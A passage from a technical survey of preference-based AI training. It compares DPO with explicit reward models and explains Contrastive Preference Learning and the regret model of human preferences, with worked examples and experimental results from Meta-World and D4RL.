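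DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its outputs can also get worse with too much optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), again including Hejna, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As the models moved further from the reference model, their summaries first improved and then got worse, as judged by GPT-4. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The problem was less severe for the largest models.

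This again happens because comparisons leave some things undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the only data is that one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that does the same minimizes the DPO loss. A policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and puts 99% on C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so this leaves a lot of room for error.

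In both the two-phase method and DPO, the comparisons don't determine the reward for unseen responses. But DPO's implied reward is tied to the policy, so any mistake about an unseen response immediately changes how often the model produces it.

### When a separate reward model does better

In theory, a separate reward model adds nothing if it can represent the same rewards as the policy and training is exact. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but found that a separate reward model helped in practice. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same human comparisons of summaries. They then used the reward model to rank 25 new responses to each prompt and ran DPO on the best and worst. This beat ordinary DPO without any extra human comparisons.

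Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from the same data. In support, they found that much smaller reward models picked the best summary about as well as ones the size of the policy.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this explanation. They trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The models ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99% of the time but couldn't generate a single valid one. Learning to judge therefore doesn't require learning to generate, although the difficulty of generating could still explain why DPO produces weaker policies.

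Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. DPO raises the probability of particular tokens, but this may not raise the probability of a response that says the same thing in other words. In a simple test with paraphrased answers, explicit reward models ranked every pair correctly, while implicit ones got about 2% right. The next table shows the accuracy of both kinds after training on general chat comparisons, averaged over six language models.

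| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row is a clear exception, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why implicit models sometimes do better on a new subject. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, a DPO model averaged 55%, while four explicit reward models averaged between 62% and 70%. The models were trained on different data, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

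Which approach performs better also depends on what each network can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, the two-phase method does at least as well as DPO when the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy, while DPO does at least as well as the two-phase method when the reward network is too limited. For limited data, they construct a case where only a few of many features affect the reward and the two-phase method needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

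Part of a reward model's practical advantage may be that it can label new responses without asking people. In *WildReward* (2026), an explicit reward model supplied the labels for two forms of DPO. Training on responses collected in advance brought almost no improvement, but training on responses from the current policy brought clear gains. The second form also used eight responses per prompt instead of four, so when the responses were collected may not explain the whole difference.

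Developers can also combine the approaches. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes using DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. On held-out tasks, DPO raised both the average reward of a single attempt and the expected best reward from several attempts. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that use implicit rewards during reinforcement learning to score each step of a response when people or programs have labelled only the whole response.

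## Contrastive Preference Learning: training without reinforcement learning

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), the 2024 method from Hejna and colleagues, assumes that people judge a segment by its regret. Under that assumption, CPL can train the policy directly from the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Inverse Preference Learning, by contrast, scores a segment by its total reward and still needs a reinforcement learning algorithm.

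### Why total reward can be the wrong score

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. One clip shows the robot taking a step towards the goal, and another shows it taking a step away. The robot doesn't reach the goal in either clip, so both have a partial return of 0, and the standard formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time.

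Using regret leads to a different result because it compares each action with the best one available. Let $A^*(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action under the optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's starting position has a value of 0.81. Stepping towards the goal is optimal, so its advantage is 0. Stepping away leaves the robot four steps from the goal, which gives a Q-value of $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.656$ and an advantage of −0.154.

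The regret model puts these advantages into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of rewards:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^2_t, a^2_t)\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. In the corridor, the formula predicts that about 54% of answers will favour the approaching step. The preference is weak only because the goal is worth so little. If the goal were worth 10, the regret model would predict 82%, while partial return would still predict 50%.

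Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). If chance plays no part and there is no discounting, a segment's regret is the value of its first state minus the sum of its partial return and the value of its last state. Regret therefore depends on whether the segment left the robot better or worse placed. In one of their examples, a car escapes a crash but scrapes a wall, while another is still undamaged but about to hit the wall at speed. The second car has the higher partial return because it hasn't crashed yet.

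When chance affects the outcome, regret measures how good the decision was, regardless of luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either measure, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the optimal policies, which isn't true of comparisons based on partial return. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, and a gamble has even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. Someone who always picks the higher partial return will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. These rankings don't show whether to gamble, which is worthwhile only if the win is worth more than 10. The example assumes the person makes no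 random errors, since the frequency of errors would reveal something about the size of the differences in return.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 imaginary dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

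The table shows how well each model predicted answers it hadn't been fitted to. The last column gives the constant probability that would produce each loss.

| Model | Cross-entropy loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither model came close to explaining them all. The weighted mix fits separate weights to the partial return and to the values of the first and last states. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, the last state received 0.94 and the first state −0.53. The regret model would require 1 for the last state and −1 for the first, and the partial return model would require 0 for both. The participants apparently gave the value of the last state almost as much weight as the money earned during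 the clip, but subtracted only about half the value of the first state.

The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, to help tell them apart. The difference between the models may be smaller on ordinary comparisons. Unlike people watching a robot arm, the participants also knew the exact reward for everything in a simple game.

The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. Partial return did worse than moving at random on the first round of data, and reached this result only after the researchers collected a second round of comparisons designed to fix its problems.

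### Why the standard method works anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods built on partial return have worked so well even if people judge by regret. When people choose by regret, the standard method learns an estimate of the optimal advantage for each step but treats it as a reward.

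This mistake is fairly harmless. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 and all other actions have a negative one, so a policy that maximises the total still chooses the best actions. Learning is also easier, because the immediate "reward" already shows which action is best. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

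Errors in the level of the estimate cause problems. If a loop has a positive total, the policy can circle forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will try to end the task even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared the standard method with choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

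The same argument applies to chatbots. Developers usually fit a reward to single responses and then train the model as if each response ended the conversation. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which is hard to justify for a conversation with many turns. But if what they learn is an advantage, choosing the response with the highest advantage is already the right policy, whatever the discount factor.

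### Replacing the advantage with the policy

Knox and colleagues' algorithms for the regret model worked only in small grid worlds. Calculating regret requires the optimal policy, which changes whenever the estimated reward changes. Hejna and colleagues, including Knox and his co-author Scott Niekum, avoid this problem with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

In this form of reinforcement learning, the policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. It maximises

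$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right]$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Brian Ziebart showed in 2010 that the optimal policy then has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

The values used to compute $A^*$ now include the bonus. The optimal policy takes better actions exponentially more often, so an action's probability shows how good it is. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an action whose advantage is 0.154 lower than another's is about a fifth as likely to be taken.

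CPL substitutes the policy's log-probabilities for the advantages in the regret model. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\right)\right]$$

Suppose each segment has two steps, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The policy gives the preferred actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.3, and the rejected actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. The difference inside the sigmoid is $\log 3$, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 75%. Training raises this probability by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. In the Meta-World experiments, the log-probability is minus the squared distance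 between the policy's action and the recorded one, so the update moves the policy's actions towards those in the preferred segment and away from those in the rejected one.

CPL is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward network, Q-function or value function. It is named for its close resemblance to contrastive learning, which trains networks to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. DPO is the special case of CPL in which the two segments being compared are single actions taken from the same state. Hejna and colleagues suggest using CPL for multi-turn conversations, though they knew of no dataset that compared them.

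A network could also learn the advantage directly, but $e^{A/\alpha}$ would have to add up to 1 across all actions in every state, which is hard to enforce. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, and Hejna and colleagues use this to prove that any policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward.

Their main theorem shows that CPL finds the optimal policy for the reward the person has in mind, given unlimited comparisons and a network flexible enough to represent that policy. The theorem also assumes that people answer according to the regret model, with exactly the pattern of random errors in the formula. CPL also requires knowing the person's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation.

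### Actions that nobody compared

With limited data, CPL has the same weakness as DPO, because the comparisons don't determine how often the policy should take an action that nobody has judged. In Hejna and colleagues' example, people have compared only the first two of three actions and preferred each equally often. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits their answers perfectly, but so does one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. For a robot, an untested action can also lead to states that don't appear in the data.

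Hejna and colleagues fix this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, an idea adapted from An and colleagues' earlier work on learning without a reward model. Raising the probability of both segments by the same factor now reduces the loss, because $\lambda$ shrinks the increase in the rejected segment's score. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first policy in the example has a loss of 0.88 and the second has 1.43, whereas both have a loss of 0.69 without the change.

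The theorem covers only the original loss, while the main experiments use the modified one with $\lambda = 0.5$. The experiments also start by training the policy to imitate all the recorded segments, before any training on comparisons. This first step improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

### Tests on Meta-World

The main experiments use six Meta-World tasks. For each, Hejna and colleagues trained a mediocre policy that succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time, recorded 2,500 attempts and cut out segments of 64 steps. The "dense" datasets contain 2,500 segments and compare every possible pair, about 3.1 million in all. The "sparse" datasets contain 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons. The policy's input was either the positions of the objects and the arm or an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

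CPL had three main competitors:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones.
- P-IQL fits a reward network and runs offline reinforcement learning.
- PPO, the algorithm that developers have often used to train chatbots, also optimises a learned reward, but it collected 3.84 million extra steps of experience in the simulator.

The table averages the success rates in the final ICLR paper over the six tasks.

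| Data | Fine-tuning | PPO | P-IQL | CPL | Tasks where CPL beat P-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 51.3% | 59.9% | 56.2% | 66.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Positions, sparse | 51.4% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 67.9% | 5 of 6 |
| Images, dense | 53.3% | not tested | 61.5% | 64.5% | 5 of 6 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9% | not tested | 64.9% | 65.4% | 2 of 6 |

CPL clearly leads when the policy's input is positions, but its lead almost disappears with images and sparse comparisons. P-IQL improved a lot with images, perhaps because randomly shifting the images during training helped it estimate values. Each result averages only three or four runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. CPL also beat a policy that imitated the top 5% or 10% of attempts ranked by the true reward, so it did more than copy the best behaviour in the data.

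It is easier to show that CPL needs less computation. When learning from images, it took 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

Dense comparisons seem to help CPL more than P-IQL. In a separate test with 5,000 segments, adding comparisons improved CPL on every task except sliding a plate, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. Hejna and colleagues found that P-IQL's reward network was no longer fitting the data well. They had tuned every method for 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings as the data grew. Part of CPL's lead on dense data may therefore come from P-IQL being poorly tuned, although needing less retuning is also an advantage.

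The scores are also somewhat optimistic. Hejna and colleagues averaged the success rate over eight neighbouring checkpoints and all runs, then reported the highest point on the resulting curve. This is more cautious than taking the best score from each run, but it still assumes that someone knows when to stop training. That matters for CPL because supervised methods can easily overfit.

Hejna and colleagues used an expert policy, not people, to label these comparisons. They trained the policy until it always succeeded, used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret, and labelled the segment with less regret as better. Synthetic labels like these can't show whether people judge segments by regret, or how much worse CPL would perform if they don't.

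Even the synthetic labels only approximate regret. Hejna and colleagues tried four ways of calculating it that should be equivalent in theory. On the four tasks where they report this comparison, pairs of methods agreed 44% to 74% of the time. They used the method that usually agreed most with the others. If estimates from an expert policy with full access to the simulator are this uncertain, people probably can't judge regret very precisely either.

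### Tests on human preferences

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on the four D4RL datasets with human preferences that Hejna and Sadigh had used for Inverse Preference Learning. As before, a score of 100 means roughly expert performance.

| Dataset | Human queries | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
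| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL scored best on Hopper medium-expert and worst on Walker medium-replay, both by wide margins. Its average was 84.8, compared with 80.1 for P-IQL and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. In the earlier paper, P-IQL averaged 87.8 on the same four datasets. Hejna and colleagues removed the shortened training segments used there so that all methods would learn from the same data, and the two papers may also have scored their runs differently. CPL's advantage over P-IQL on human data is therefore far from certain.

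For Walker medium-replay, Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers may not follow the regret model. The people who collected the data told them that a single user had answered the queries according to rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but Hejna and colleagues didn't test it, for example by collecting new answers from someone without such rules.

A few hundred human comparisons were too few to train this version of CPL directly, so Hejna and colleagues first trained another network to predict which of two segments the user would prefer, then trained CPL on many more pairs labeled with its predictions. The network compares whole segments and gives no reward for individual steps, so CPL still needs no reinforcement learning. But the policy again depends on a learned model of people's preferences, and that model's errors can affect the result.

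### Which policy should regret be measured against?

CPL scores an action as if the robot will behave optimally from then on. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this is a mistake when the recorded behaviour comes from policies of varying quality. They define regret using the policy that actually produced the segment:

$$-\text{regret} = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

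CPL uses $Q^*$ where this formula has $Q^{\pi}$. In the corridor, suppose the robot steps towards the goal but its policy then wastes two steps before continuing. CPL gives the first step an advantage of 0 because it was the best move. Ignoring the entropy bonus, Cho and colleagues' definition gives $0.9^4 - 0.81 = -0.154$, the same advantage that CPL gives to stepping away.

Cho and colleagues are concerned that CPL can mistake the effects of a bad policy for randomness in the environment. Suppose one state leads to a better result under the optimal policy, but another leads to a better result under a weaker policy. Comparisons from the two policies will seem to contradict each other. A method that treats all the data as optimal can explain this only by assuming that the environment is random, and may then learn the wrong preference. Policy-labeled Preference Learning records which policy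 produced each segment, and its loss includes an extra term for how far that policy is likely to stray from the optimal one later. Cho and colleagues report significant improvements in offline learning on simulated control tasks, including Meta-World, where they tested data from both single and mixed policies.

The method requires information that many datasets lack, such as which policy produced each recording. It also assumes that people's answers depend on what the robot's policy would have done next. Someone watching a two-second clip doesn't know this, so the assumption isn't obviously true.

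Another option is to change how people answer. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that training or a different interface could encourage people to follow the regret model, and they called for such methods again in their 2023 paper. The single user's rules for Walker medium-replay suggest that people can follow a deliberate procedure when they answer, though that procedure may have been wrong for CPL. If people could learn to judge by regret, their answers would fit CPL's assumption better. They would still need to recognise optimal behaviour, which gets harder as the task becomes less familiar.
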